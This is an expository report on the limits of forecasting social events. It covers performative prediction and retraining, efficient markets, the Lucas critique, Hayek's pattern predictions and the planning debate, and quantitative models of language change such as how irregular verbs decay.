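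Her method of correction causes the swings as much as the public's reaction does. If she moved only halfway from her old forecast to the last result, she would go from 4,100 to 3,975, and her distance from the fixed point would shrink to a quarter of its size each week. This remedy fails when the reaction is self-fulfilling and each extra forecast case leads to 1.5 extra real ones, because even a small step towards the last result then takes her further from the fixed point.

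### Performative prediction

Many organisations make forecasts with machine-learned models and retrain them regularly on new data. Retraining is the same as correcting each forecast by the last result, except that it adjusts a whole model instead of one number. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts, and ask when repeated retraining converges.

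Let θ stand for the numbers that define a model, and D(θ) for the distribution of data that people produce once the model is in use. The reaction is ε-sensitive if, for any two models,

W(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε × ‖θ − θ′‖

Here ‖θ − θ′‖ is the distance between the two models. W is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance the data points must move to turn one distribution into the other. A low ε means similar models lead to similar behaviour.

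A model is performatively stable if no other model does better on the data that it produces itself. Retraining a stable model gives back the same model. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ / β

where γ measures how sharply the model's loss rises as one moves away from the best model, and β how much the slope of the loss can change when the data change. After k rounds, the distance from the stable model is at most (εβ/γ)ᵏ times the original distance.

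For a single number scored by squared error, γ and β are equal, so the condition is that ε is below 1. In the weekly cases example, ε is the coefficient. At 0.25, the distance shrinks to a quarter of its previous value each week, as in the table, and at 1.5 the condition fails.

Perdomo and colleagues also showed that retraining may never converge if any one of their assumptions is dropped. The most doubtful assumption in practice is that similar models lead to similar behaviour. Doctors treat patients whose predicted risk is above a cut-off, and schools use cut-offs to decide which pupils get extra help, so a tiny change in a prediction can change whether someone is treated or helped.

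### Random forecasts and their limits

Recent work avoids this assumption by letting the forecaster choose forecasts at random. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that if outcomes stay within fixed bounds, a forecaster can efficiently find random forecasts that are calibrated however people react to them, without knowing the reaction in advance.

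In the school closure example, a forecaster who tosses a coin each week and publishes either 5,000 or 5,001 will see 7,000 cases in half the weeks and 3,000 in the other half. Her forecasts and the cases both average about 5,000, but she is wrong by about 2,000 every week, so a hospital manager would learn almost nothing from her forecasts.

Perdomo gives a more extreme example. An event's probability is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point below it otherwise. A forecaster who chooses at random between 50% and a very slightly higher number is almost perfectly calibrated. But the event then happens about half the time, and her average squared error is about 0.25, the worst that any fixed forecast could get. If she had announced 0%, the event would have happened only 1% of the time and her error would have been 0.01, the same as if she had announced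 100%.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish between two ways a forecaster can predict accurately: she can learn the current pattern, or she can steer people towards one that is easier to predict. A forecaster judged only on accuracy has a reason to steer, whether or not the result is good for anyone. The Imperial projection, by contrast, was useful because it helped to prevent the outcome it described.

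Stability has a similar weakness. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which the only stable model has the highest loss once people have reacted to it, yet retraining still converges to it for some values of ε. A company could see its model stop changing and conclude that nothing was wrong, because it collects no data on how people would have behaved under a different model.

### Extensions in 2026

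*On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that finding a stable model becomes abruptly harder once the reaction is too strong for ordinary retraining. When εβ/γ is only slightly above 1, finding even an approximately stable model can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, and most computer scientists expect no fast method for that. This result applies to models with many parameters. When the forecast is a single number and the reaction is continuous, a forecaster can narrow down the answer by trying values. At a coefficient of 1.5, for example, publishing a forecast of 5,000 cases leads to 2,500, and publishing 2,500 leads to 6,250, so the correct forecast lies between 2,500 and 5,000.

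Random choice also helps here. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) studies "no-regret" algorithms, a large family of standard learning methods whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight. It shows that if a forecaster runs one and then picks at random among the models it produced, the mixture is close to stable, no matter how people react.

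Such a mixture may require very many trials. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, note that a large platform may collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but release a new model only a few dozen times a year. Each extra digit of accuracy multiplies the number of releases needed with the earlier method, but with theirs it only adds a roughly fixed number that depends on how many parameters the model has.

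They also show that when εβ/γ is at most 1, the forecaster can average the models in such a mixture to get one stable model. This works even when εβ/γ equals 1, where ordinary retraining may never settle. For instance, if cases equalled 10,000 minus the forecast, a forecaster who started at 4,000 would alternate between 4,000 and 6,000 forever, but the average of the two, 5,000, would be correct.

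Retraining also converges more easily if only part of the data responds to the model. According to *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026), if at least a share α of the data is unaffected, retraining converges when (1 − α)εβ/γ is below 1. With a coefficient of 1.5 and 40% of cases unaffected, this value is 0.9, so the weekly corrections would slowly converge.

All these results come from proofs. They show what a forecaster could achieve under stated conditions, but they do not measure how strongly people react to forecasts of epidemics or elections.

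### What the forecaster still has to know

The 1954 theorem proves that a correct forecast exists but does not give its value. Palacio-Vera points out that to calculate it, the forecaster has to know the public's whole reaction, including how far people will believe her. Suppose the coefficient in the example is 0.25 when half the public believes the forecast and 0.5 when everyone does. The correct forecast is 8,000 cases if half the public believes it and about 6,667 if everyone does. If she publishes 8,000 and everyone believes it, there will be 6,000 cases.

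Palacio-Vera argues that a forecaster does not always need to know how many people will believe her. In his model, people expect others to behave in a certain way and revise that expectation when it proves wrong. If enough of them prefer to do the opposite of what they expect from others, as drivers do when they avoid a road they expect to be busy, the group settles into a stable pattern. A forecaster who can predict that pattern privately can then publish her forecast and still be right. This is plausible for traffic, where drivers make the same choice every day and soon discover their mistakes, but less convincing for a new epidemic, because people have had no time to settle into a pattern.

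Retraining doesn't require anyone to know the reaction beforehand, but it takes many rounds, and the reaction must stay the same throughout. In the basic framework, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner assume that using the same model again always produces the same data. But a public that has lived through one lockdown may respond differently to the next warning. A forecaster also gets very few attempts at a new pandemic or a presidential election.

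A correct forecast may also fail to exist even without a threshold. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, extended Grunberg and Modigliani's question to an economy with uncertainty, where traders act on the forecast. He found that even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

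Finally, there may be several correct forecasts. Suppose that if a newspaper predicts that a share x of depositors will withdraw their money from a bank, the share that does so is

R(x) = 3x² − 2x³

Only forecasts of 0%, 50% and 100% come true, and the 50% forecast is unstable. If the newspaper predicts that 40% will withdraw, about 35% do. If it then predicts 35%, about 28% do, and so on until hardly anyone withdraws. If it starts at 60%, the same process ends with everyone withdrawing. An economist could know this formula exactly and still not know whether the bank will survive, because that depends on which forecast the newspaper prints.

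## Market prices

Traders can change a price by acting on a forecast, even if they never publish it. Someone who expects tin to become more expensive can buy some today, and the purchase pushes the price up. This makes market prices very hard to predict. Yet the same prices help millions of people respond sensibly to events they have never heard of.

### What a tin user needs to know

*The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) explains this with an example. Suppose a new use for tin appears somewhere in the world, or a source of tin disappears. The few people with direct knowledge of the change buy more tin or sell less, and the price rises. A cannery on another continent sees only the higher price. It uses less tin or switches to another material, whose price then rises too, so the users of that material also economise. The effect spreads to that material's own substitutes and to everything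 made from them. Tens of thousands of people end up using less tin, though hardly any of them know why.

No single person holds all the knowledge behind the new price. A mining engineer may know how long a flooded shaft will stay closed, and a cannery manager may know that she could pack half her fruit in glass instead of tin, but neither has to tell the other. Hayek stresses that tin users don't need to know whether demand rose or supply fell.

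A price is therefore a coarse-grained description of the market. It shows how scarce tin is compared with other things, but not why. The causes make little difference when deciding how much tin to use today, but they matter more for longer-term decisions. A manager considering buying machinery for glass jars would like to know whether the mine will reopen in two weeks or never, and she can't learn that from today's price alone.

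Hayek also doubts that statistics could do the same job as prices. Statisticians have to group together things that differ in place or quality, and the right decision may depend on those differences. One of his examples of the knowledge this leaves out is a shipper's knowledge of which cargo ships are sailing half-empty.

Economic totals are much steadier than their details. Hayek thinks goods keep flowing because people adjust every day, with one supplier stepping in when another fails to deliver, which is a case of damping feedback. He rejects the explanation that accidents average out, as they do over a thousand coin tosses, because he thinks an economy has too few parts for that. He is probably right about a factory with three suppliers, but less so about bread, since thousands of shoppers choose fairly independently. Either way, someone can forecast tomorrow's bread supply without knowing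 which adjustments will produce it.

### A rise that everyone expects

Suppose everyone learns that a share priced at £100 today will be worth £110 tomorrow. Nobody will sell it for £100, and buyers will pay almost £110, so the price rises today and hardly changes tomorrow. A correct public forecast can still exist, as the fixed-point theorem allows, but it would be a forecast of little further change.

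The argument also works when people are uncertain. Let V be what an asset will finally pay and Iₜ the information that traders have on day t. If the price is their best estimate, then Pₜ = E[V | Iₜ]. What they should expect tomorrow's price to be is

E[Pₜ₊₁ | Iₜ] = E[ E[V | Iₜ₊₁] | Iₜ ] = E[V | Iₜ] = Pₜ

The middle step holds because anyone who expected to raise her estimate tomorrow would already have a reason to raise it today. So only unpredictable news moves the price. The economist Paul Samuelson published a proof of this kind in 1965. The equation leaves out interest and any extra return investors demand for taking risks.

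Yudkowsky (2009) named this property in *Markets are Anti-Inductive*. Induction means expecting a past pattern to continue. Traders who notice a profitable pattern in a market act on it until it is no longer profitable, so a pattern that people could have exploited in the past should not be exploitable in the future.

The word can mislead, because it applies to prices and not necessarily to the events behind them. Yudkowsky illustrated his point with a biased coin, as a humorous exaggeration, and one reader replied that traders' beliefs cannot change a coin's bias. Suppose a coin of unknown bias has landed heads nine times in a row. If every bias was equally likely at the start, the chance of another head is 10/11, by the same arithmetic as in the urn with two songs. A contract that pays $1 for heads on the next toss should therefore cost about 91 cents. After a head, the price of a new contract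 on the following toss would rise to 11/12 of a dollar, and after a tail it would fall to 10/12. On average, tomorrow's price is

(10/11 × 11/12) + (1/11 × 10/12) = 10/11

which is the same as today's. The toss is easy to predict, but there is no money to be made from predicting it.

Sometimes trading does change the events being forecast. In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, readers discussed securities that bundled many mortgages together on the theory that the borrowers would default independently. One reader argued that defaults do not become correlated just because investors believe they are uncorrelated. Another answered that people and companies who lose money on such securities have mortgages of their own and employ people who have mortgages, so one loss can start a chain of defaults. The second reader did not claim that this had happened. If it did happen, a model fitted to earlier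 defaults would fail because investors had relied on it.

### Why some ignorance has to remain

If market prices already reflected all information, nobody could profit from gathering it, so nobody would pay to gather it, and prices would have no information to reflect. *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) presents a model of this paradox.

An asset's return is u = θ + ε. Any trader can learn θ by paying c, but nobody can learn ε in advance. Traders who have paid buy more when θ is high, which raises the price. The others see only the price and try to infer θ from it. They cannot infer it exactly because the asset's supply also varies at random, so a high price may just mean that supply is low.

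As more traders pay for information, prices reveal more of it, and paying becomes less worthwhile. Traders stop switching when the informed and the uninformed do equally well after the cost. At that point, if some traders are informed and others are not,

1 − ρ² = (e²ᵃᶜ − 1) / n

Here ρ² is the squared correlation between the price and θ, or the share of the knowable variation that anyone can read from the price. The letter a measures how much traders dislike risk, and n is the variance of θ divided by the variance of ε. If n is 1, so that half the variation in returns is knowable, the formula gives:

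| Cost of information times risk aversion (ac) | Share of θ's variance revealed by the price (ρ²) |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 98% |
| 0.05 | 89% |
| 0.20 | 51% |
| 0.35 or more | 0%, because nobody pays |

The random variation in supply does not appear in the formula. When supply varies more, the price is at first less informative. This makes private information more valuable, so more traders buy it until the price is as informative as before.

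Without such noise, no equilibrium exists. If some traders paid to learn θ, the price would reveal it to everyone, so nobody would have a reason to pay. But if nobody paid, the first trader to do so would profit, provided the cost was low enough.

Grossman and Stiglitz could prove these results only for a particular example, with normally distributed returns and one kind of attitude to risk, but the underlying argument is more general. As long as information costs something, prices must differ from true values by enough to pay the people who look for it. A forecaster can therefore sometimes beat a market, but she should expect the difficulty to roughly match the reward.

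### Ninety-seven predictors after publication

Academic journals have published many characteristics that predicted which shares would do well. *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (McLean and Pontiff, 2016) examines what happens after investors read about them.

McLean and Pontiff took 97 predictors from 80 studies. For each predictor, they usually ranked shares by it, bought the fifth that the original study rated best and sold short the fifth it rated worst, which means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back at a lower price. They compared three periods: the years the original study covered, the time from then until publication, and the time after publication. The middle period averaged 56 months, and the data ran to 2013.

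| Period | Average monthly return | Decline from the original study, comparing each predictor with itself |
|---|---|---|
| Covered by the original study | 0.582% | |
| After that, but before publication | 0.402% | 26% |
| After publication | 0.264% | 58% |

The declines in the last column come from a regression, so they differ slightly from those you would get by comparing the averages.

The predictors may have worked for three reasons, each of which implies something different about later returns. The first is chance. If researchers test 1,000 worthless signals at the usual 5% threshold, about 50 will appear to work, and their returns should vanish as soon as the original data end. The second is risk. If the high returns reward investors for holding riskier shares, publication should not affect them, because learning about the reward does not make investors more willing to take the risk.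 The third is that investors had mispriced the shares, in which case the returns should shrink once people learn of the mistake and trade on it.

Chance explains at most the 26% decline before publication, because investors who read early drafts may have caused some of it. McLean and Pontiff attribute the remaining 32 percentage points to trading by investors who had learned of the research. Consistent with this, trading in the shares increased after publication, and investors sold more of the predicted losers short. Returns also fell less for shares that were costly or risky to trade, such as those that seldom change hands.

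Whether publication caused the decline is less certain. Signals found by brute-force computer searches of past data kept 51% of their original returns on average, compared with 53% for published predictors. The two groups could have weakened for different reasons, since a brute-force search turns up more flukes. But because the declines are so similar, the fall in returns alone cannot show how much investors learned from journals.

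McLean and Pontiff could also reject the hypothesis that the predictors' returns had disappeared. A forecaster can be fairly confident that newly published trading rules will, on average, earn less than they did in the published studies, but she can't say how much any particular rule will earn.

### A policy that undermines its own statistics

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas pointed out a similar problem for governments. Economists were using relationships in past data to predict the effects of new policies. But those data reflected decisions people made while expecting the old policies, and a new policy could change how they behave. This argument is now called the Lucas critique.

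Suppose a country's unemployment rate u depends on how far inflation π differs from the inflation πᵉ that people expected:

u = 6 − 0.5 × (π − πᵉ)

When inflation is unexpectedly high, firms can charge more for their products while paying the wages they agreed earlier, so they hire more people and unemployment falls. In a hypothetical economy, inflation has varied unpredictably around 2% for decades, and everyone has expected 2%. An economist who ignores expectations finds that the line u = 7 − 0.5π fits the data perfectly, where u is the unemployment rate and π is the inflation rate, both in percent. She tells the government that it can cut unemployment from 6% to 4% by raising inflation to 6%.

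| | Inflation | Expected inflation | Unemployment predicted by the fitted line | Actual unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the policy | 2% | 2% | 6% | 6% |
| First year | 6% | 2% | 4% | 4% |
| After people adjust | 6% | 6% | 4% | 6% |
| First year back at 2% | 2% | 6% | 6% | 8% |

The policy works as long as it surprises people. Once they expect 6% inflation, they ask for higher wages, and unemployment returns to its old rate, but with higher inflation. If the government then reverses the policy, unemployment rises to 8% for a time.

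More data from the years before the policy would not have helped the economist, because expected inflation had never changed. She needed a theory that included expected inflation. Lucas proposed modelling what people want and how they form expectations, because these should change less than their behaviour does when policy changes. But it is hard to know which features of behaviour will stay the same.

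### Organised complexity

Inflation was high when Hayek gave his Nobel lecture, *The Pretence of Knowledge* (1974), and he blamed economists for recommending the policies that had caused it. In his account, which differs from Lucas's, new money draws workers into jobs that can last only while the money keeps coming, perhaps only while it comes faster and faster. But the lecture is mainly about the more general question of what kind of prediction is possible in fields like economics.

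Hayek borrowed the distinction between unorganised and organised complexity from the mathematician Warren Weaver. In unorganised complexity, a scientist can replace facts about individual elements with frequencies, as with independent coin tosses. In organised complexity, the result also depends on how the elements are connected, so frequencies are not enough. To predict a particular event, the scientist would need full information about each element.

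Hayek's example is a ball game between players of about equal skill. Someone who knew the state of every player's attention, heart, lungs and muscles at each moment could probably predict who would win. Nobody can collect those facts, so the result is beyond scientific prediction. But a spectator who knows the rules of various games can soon tell which one the players are playing, and what kinds of things they will and won't do. Hayek calls this a pattern prediction, which describes the kind of order that will appear but not the particular events.

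Hayek's "The Theory of Complex Phenomena" (1964) compares a theory of a complex system, such as a market, to a set of algebraic equations with the numbers left blank. The equations define a class of patterns, and each set of numbers gives one member of the class. Most sciences can fill in the numbers later, but in economics the equations may be the final result, because nobody will ever have the numbers. Such a theory gives what Hayek calls an "explanation of the principle", which shows how something works without accounting for each case. His best example is Darwin's theory of natural selection, which explains how species arise but does not predict which ones will.

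In this report's terms, Hayek describes systems in which most forecasting problems are non-reducible and the few reducible ones are all about general features. He underrates the cases in between, where averages can still be useful even though the elements are connected. For example, household income and next year's births in a country both arise from organised complexity, but forecasters can give useful numbers for them without knowing everyone involved.

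### Rent control: what follows and what does not

Price ceilings are a good test of what a pattern prediction can offer. Suppose that at a monthly rent of p pounds, tenants in a town want 12,000 − 5p flats and landlords offer 2,000 + 5p. Supply equals demand at £1,000, with 7,000 flats let. If the council forbids rents above £800, tenants want 8,000 flats but landlords offer only 6,000, so 2,000 would-be tenants cannot find a flat.

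Nobody knows the real numbers, but the shortage does not depend on them. Let D(p) be the quantity that people want at price p, S(p) the quantity offered, and p* the price at which they are equal. If people want less when the price rises, and sellers do not offer less, then at any lower price p

D(p) > D(p*) = S(p*) ≥ S(p)

So there is a shortage at every price below p*. The forecaster needs to know only which way people respond to price changes, and she can be nearly certain of that without a survey.

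The argument does not predict the size of the shortage, which depends on how quickly landlords can change the number of flats. If they cannot change it quickly, the shortage in the example is 1,000 flats instead of 2,000. The argument also does not predict who will get the flats or what form the shortage will take. Hayek noted in 1945 that when an official price cannot move, people adjust the other terms of the contract. Landlords may skip repairs or demand a payment for the keys, and tenants may queue for years or pay bribes.

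The prediction also requires that the ceiling be below p*, that the authorities enforce it, and that landlords compete. A single landlord who owned the whole town might keep some flats empty to drive up rents. A ceiling could remove the reason to do so and lead to more lettings. Hayek similarly says that competition produces its results only among a fairly large number of people.

A forecaster could get the size of the shortage wrong for two reasons, which the philosopher Scott Scheall separates in *Lesser Degrees of Explanation*. The data problem is that she has the right equations but not the numbers to put in them, such as how strongly landlords respond to rents. The theory problem is that the equations leave something out. If landlords can sell their flats to owner-occupiers and she has no term for that, she will get the wrong answer even with perfect data on every term she has. The economist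 with the fitted line also had a theory problem, because her equation had no term for expectations.

Hayek wrote mostly about the data problem, but Scheall shows that his method also implies a problem of incomplete theory. Scheall ranks predictions by how many possible events they rule out, from 0 for a prediction that rules out nothing to 1 for one that rules out all but a single event. A complete theory with no data gives a pattern prediction, which falls between 0 and 1. An incomplete theory with no data gives only part of the pattern. Some missing pieces matter more than others, so we can't say in general whether a fuller theory with less data rules out more than a thinner theory with more data.

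The distinction is useful in practice because better measurement helps with a data problem, whereas a forecaster with a theory problem may collect more data for years and become more confident in the wrong answer.

### Can a pattern prediction be wrong?

A forecast deserves credit for being right only if it could have been wrong. Hayek insists that pattern predictions can be refuted, since they exclude some events. Scheall agrees, but adds that no single observation forces anyone to give up a theory. If a city capped rents and no shortage appeared, a defender of the theory could say that the cap was too high to matter or that landlords were ignoring it.

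Whether that defence is legitimate depends on when someone checks the conditions. Before the cap takes effect, an economist can record current rents, the number of landlords and the penalties for overcharging, and then commit to a forecast of a shortage, which is wrong if none appears.

Hayek's theory of unemployment does worse on this test. He says the correct explanation is that unemployment arises because relative prices and wages have moved away from the levels at which all workers would find jobs. But he also writes that nobody can know those levels, and that economists therefore cannot test the theory statistically. He names one result that would count against it, a general rise in wages that caused no unemployment although the money supply stayed constant, but this tests only part of the theory.

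Hayek also predicted that heavy unemployment would return once inflation stopped accelerating. When Britain and the United States brought inflation down in the early 1980s, unemployment did rise sharply. But the last row of the inflation table leads to the same prediction without any of his claims about misdirected labour. Because pattern predictions rule out relatively little, rival theories often share them, and a successful prediction may not show which theory is right.

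### A limit of principle or of computing power

Hayek concedes that it is "just conceptually possible" for one mind with all the information to reach the same solution as the market. In 1974 he says that it should be easy to put the data into the equations with modern computers, and that the real difficulty is finding out the facts. So he did not base his case on slow computers or think that faster ones would solve the problem.

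In 1920 the economist Ludwig von Mises argued that a socialist economy without markets for materials and machinery could not calculate rationally. Oskar Lange replied in the 1930s that a planning board could set prices itself, raising them when a good ran short and lowering them when it piled up. According to Econlib, Hayek went further than Mises, arguing that even if everyone in a planned economy were well motivated, the planners would lack information that only market prices reveal.

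The case for computation has become much stronger since then. In the 1960s Lange himself suggested that computers had made the market out of date as a calculating device. Paul Cockshott and Allin Cottrell argued in the 1990s that planning a whole economy is feasible because each product directly uses only a small share of all the others. To see why this helps, let d be the list of goods that people are to receive, and let A be a table of how much of each product goes into making one unit of each other product. The total output x that the economy needs is

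x = d + Ad + A²d + A³d + …

The first term is the goods themselves, the second is what goes into making them, the third is what goes into making those inputs, and so on. Suppose there are 10 million products with 100 direct inputs each. Calculating each new term from the previous one takes a billion multiplications. If inputs make up half of each product's value, each term adds half as much value as the one before, and after 30 terms less than a billionth of the total is missing. A computer that does a billion multiplications a second would finish in about half a minute.

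That answers the objection that the calculations are too long, at least for a given list of goods. Choosing the best list is harder. Supporters of planning can also answer part of Hayek's objection about facts. Shops, warehouses and vehicles now record what people buy and where goods are, minute by minute, so a planner need not wait for an aggregated yearly report. A machine-learned model might infer things from these records that no manager could put into words. Large retailers already move goods among thousands of shops by central instruction, without an internal market. And the planner only has to do better than markets whose prices leave out pollution.

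Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, accepts that algorithms often predict better than people do where large data sets link inputs to outcomes, as in decisions about bail. In *The Use of Algorithms in Society*, he argues that algorithms do badly where outcomes depend on social interaction, hidden preferences or sudden shocks, and he compares these limits to those Hayek saw in planners. He leaves open whether, and to what extent, more data might overcome them. Marian Tupy and Peter Boettke defended Hayek's side of this question in 2025.

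Three difficulties seem to remain even with better computers. First, the retailers record choices made at market prices, and they also buy from suppliers and hire workers at market prices. A planner who abolished the markets would lose the source of the data. She could set prices by algorithm and watch how people respond, but this is Lange's proposal with a faster planning board, and it still relies on prices. Hayek thought even a single all-knowing mind would need numbers like prices to avoid reworking the entire plan after every small change.

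Second, people would respond to the planner. If factories get more steel by reporting that they need it, they will overstate their needs. A model trained on honest reports would then fail for the reason Lucas gave. Gathering information also takes effort, and people have to be paid to do it, as in Grossman and Stiglitz's market.

Third, some of the facts do not exist yet. A planner in 2006 with a record of every mobile phone sale could not have looked up what people would pay for an iPhone. Apple did not know either. It began selling the phone in June 2007 for up to $599 and cut that price to $399 about ten weeks later.

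The first two difficulties are practical, and better incentives or less intrusive measurement might reduce them. The third is closer to a fundamental limit, but it applies to companies as well as to planners. Markets deal with it by letting many companies guess and making each bear the losses from its own mistakes. A planner could allow such experiments too. No country has tried to run a whole economy with today's computers, so how well that would work is still disputed, and the failures of Soviet planning are only partial evidence.

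## Language

Like a system of prices, a language is an emergent institution. Nobody planned the change in English from "Say you?" to "Do you say?". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Friedrich Hayek* compares language with prices. Both help people know what to expect from one another, and no authority has to decide what rice should cost or what it should be called.

A forecaster who knew how much rice people would buy and sell at every price could work out the market price. But even if she knew exactly what people want from a word for rice, she could not tell which word they will use, because the choice is arbitrary and any other sound would serve as well if everyone used it.

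### How politeness lowered a word

The linguist Rudi Keller argues in *On Language Change* (1994) that changes in language can be explained. Ladstätter summarises his method in *Die "unsichtbare Hand" in der Sprache* (2004). A linguist first states what individual speakers want and the circumstances in which they speak, then shows how their separate choices add up, and finally describes the result. Keller calls this an invisible-hand explanation, after Adam Smith, and illustrates it with the path that walkers wear across a lawn.

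One of Keller's examples is the German word *Frau*. In medieval German, *frouwe* meant a noble lady, and the ordinary word for a woman was *wîp*. Today *Frau* is the ordinary word, and *Weib* is usually an insult. Keller's explanation starts from a custom of gallantry, under which a speaker would rather address a woman with a word that is too grand than with one that is too humble.

Suppose that one woman in twenty is noble and that everyone calls her *Frau*. Speakers then begin to use the word for other women too:

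| Other women whom speakers call *Frau* | Share of women called *Frau* who are noble |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 10% | 34% |
| 50% | 10% |
| All | 5% |

As more speakers use *Frau* out of courtesy, it becomes a weaker sign of rank. *Weib* implies no opinion of the woman while it is the usual word, but once most people say *Frau*, anyone who says *Weib* is withholding a courtesy. Each speaker only wants to be polite to one woman, but together they make *Frau* the ordinary word, and it no longer conveys special respect.

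Ladstätter looked for a similar process in 26,000 job advertisements from 1950 to 1999. Employers increasingly wrote *Mitarbeiter*, a general word for a staff member, where they had once asked for a clerk or a factory worker.

Keller's account of *Frau* is incomplete. Nübling (2011) distinguishes at least three ways in which German words for women lost standing: they dropped in social rank, came to name a function, or took on a biological or sexual meaning. Gallantry can explain the loss of rank, but it is harder to see how it would turn *Magd*, once a word for a girl, into a word for a maidservant. An invisible-hand explanation is also a "conjectural history", a phrase Keller takes from the Scottish philosopher Dugald Stewart. It shows how a change could have happened, which is much easier to do once the result is known.

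Keller's theory offers pattern predictions in Hayek's sense. Speakers who want to be polite, amusing or noticed, or to save effort, change the language, while those who want to be understood or to fit in keep it stable. A forecaster can therefore expect polite words to lose their politeness, but she can't say when, or which words will replace them. She can be most confident in the least specific forecast, that a language will change. In *Der evolutionäre Sprachbegriff*, Keller imagines a linguist travelling to meet an unknown people, and observes that the linguist would certainly not expect to find a language that had never changed.

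### The half-life of an irregular verb

Some changes in language allow numerical forecasts. Most English verbs form the past tense with -ed, but irregular verbs such as *sing* do not. Lieberman, Michel and colleagues (2007), in *Quantifying the evolutionary dynamics of language*, searched 11 reference works for verbs that were irregular in Old English, around the year 800, and that people still use. They found 177. Of these, 145 were still irregular in the Middle English of about 1200, and 98 are irregular today. They then grouped the verbs by how often each occurs in a modern collection of 17.9 million words:

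| Share of all verb uses | Examples | Irregular in Old English | In Middle English | Today | Estimated half-life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1 in 10 | be, have | 2 | 2 | 2 | 38,800 years |
| 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | come, say | 11 | 11 | 11 | 14,400 years |
| 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | begin, help | 37 | 37 | 33 | 5,400 years |
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | sing, bake | 65 | 57 | 37 | 2,000 years |
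| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | dive, grip | 50 | 29 | 14 | 700 years |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million | slink, chide | 12 | 9 | 1 | 300 years |

The half-life is the time it takes for half the irregular verbs in a group to become regular. No verb in the top two groups has done so yet, so those two half-lives are extrapolations.

Lieberman and colleagues found that the half-life grows with the square root of a verb's frequency, so a verb that people use 100 times less often becomes regular 10 times as fast. Two steps down the table, the half-life is only about seven times shorter, probably because the average frequencies of those groups differ by less than a factor of 100. Rare verbs probably become regular faster because people seldom hear their past tense, so they learn the irregular form less readily, forget it sooner, and then add -ed.

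To forecast the number of irregular verbs, let h be a group's half-life. After t years, the share of the group that is still irregular is

2^(−t/h)

Of the 37 surviving irregular verbs with a half-life of 2,000 years, 37 × 2^(−0.25), or about 31, should still be irregular after 500 more years. The same calculation for every group gives a total of about 84 verbs. Lieberman and colleagues forecast 83 for the year 2500.

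If each verb became regular independently of the others, the standard deviation of this total would be only about three verbs. The forecast works like one for a thousand coin tosses, and it likewise gives little information about individual cases. Lieberman and colleagues did, however, name *wed* as the verb most likely to become regular next, because it is among the rarest modern irregular verbs.

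The forecast's main weakness is that it assumes constant rates. The data cover only three points in time, so they cannot show whether the rate changed between them. *Quantifying the evolutionary dynamics of German verbs* reports that frequency matters in German too, but that few verbs became regular before the Early Modern period, and then many did. A forecast based on the German rate in the Middle Ages would have predicted far too few changes.

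According to *Internal and External Dynamics in Language*, the number of irregular verbs in American English stayed largely constant over 160 years. This is weaker evidence against the forecast than it seems, because the half-lives in the table imply that only about five of the 98 irregular verbs should have become regular in that time. A few regular verbs becoming irregular could have offset that change.

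### Chance or preference

Knowing why a single verb's forms are changing helps to forecast how it will change. Speakers may prefer one form, which linguists call selection, by analogy with biology. The change may also be drift, which comes from chance differences in the forms people hear and repeat.

Researchers describe both drift and selection with the Wright–Fisher model from genetics. In the model, people use a verb's past tense N times in each generation, and each use copies a random one from the generation before. Without selection, if the regular form has a share x, its expected share in the next generation is also x, with a standard deviation of √(x(1 − x)/N). Selection of strength s multiplies the odds of copying the regular form, x/(1 − x), by eˢ in each generation.

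Suppose the regular form starts at 50% and s is 0.05. Without chance variation, 25 generations would raise its share to 78%. But if N is 100, drift alone produces a standard deviation of 24 percentage points over that time, so a rise of 28 points would not be unusual. If N is 10,000, the standard deviation is 2.5 points, and chance could hardly explain the same rise. N measures how little chance matters, not the number of speakers, and it tends to be larger for words that people use often.

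If only drift operates, one form still eventually replaces the others. A form's expected share never changes, and its final share is either 0 or 1, so its chance of replacing the others equals its present share. A form with 20% of uses today has a 20% chance of doing so.

Newberry, Ahern and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting evolutionary forces in language change*, tested 36 verbs for selection, using American texts from 1810 to 2009 with about 700,000 uses of these verbs in the past tense. They grouped the years into periods and divided each change in a form's share by a measure of how large drift would typically make it:

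Y = (v₂ − v₁) / √(2v₁(1 − v₁)(t₂ − t₁))

Here v₁ and v₂ are the shares at times t₁ and t₂. Over ten years, a rise from 90% to 96% counts for as much as a rise from 50% to 60%, because drift moves a share less when it is near 0% or 100%. Under drift alone, Y averages zero. If the average is too far from zero to be plausibly due to chance, the test indicates selection.

Six verbs showed evidence of selection at the usual 5% threshold. Speakers seemed to favour the irregular forms *lit*, *woke*, *snuck* and *dove*, and the regular forms *weaved* and *smelled*. Newberry and colleagues estimate that about 30% of such findings are false. For most of the other verbs, drift was enough to explain the changes, though weak selection may also have been present.

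These results go against two of the 2007 forecasts. Lieberman and colleagues had listed *dive* among the rarer verbs likely to become regular early, but *dove* was gaining on *dived*. Newberry and colleagues suggest that *dove* spread because it rhymes with *drove*, which people said more often once cars became common. They also found weak evidence that speakers favour *wed* over *wedded*. It passed only a looser threshold, at which they expect 45% of findings to be false.

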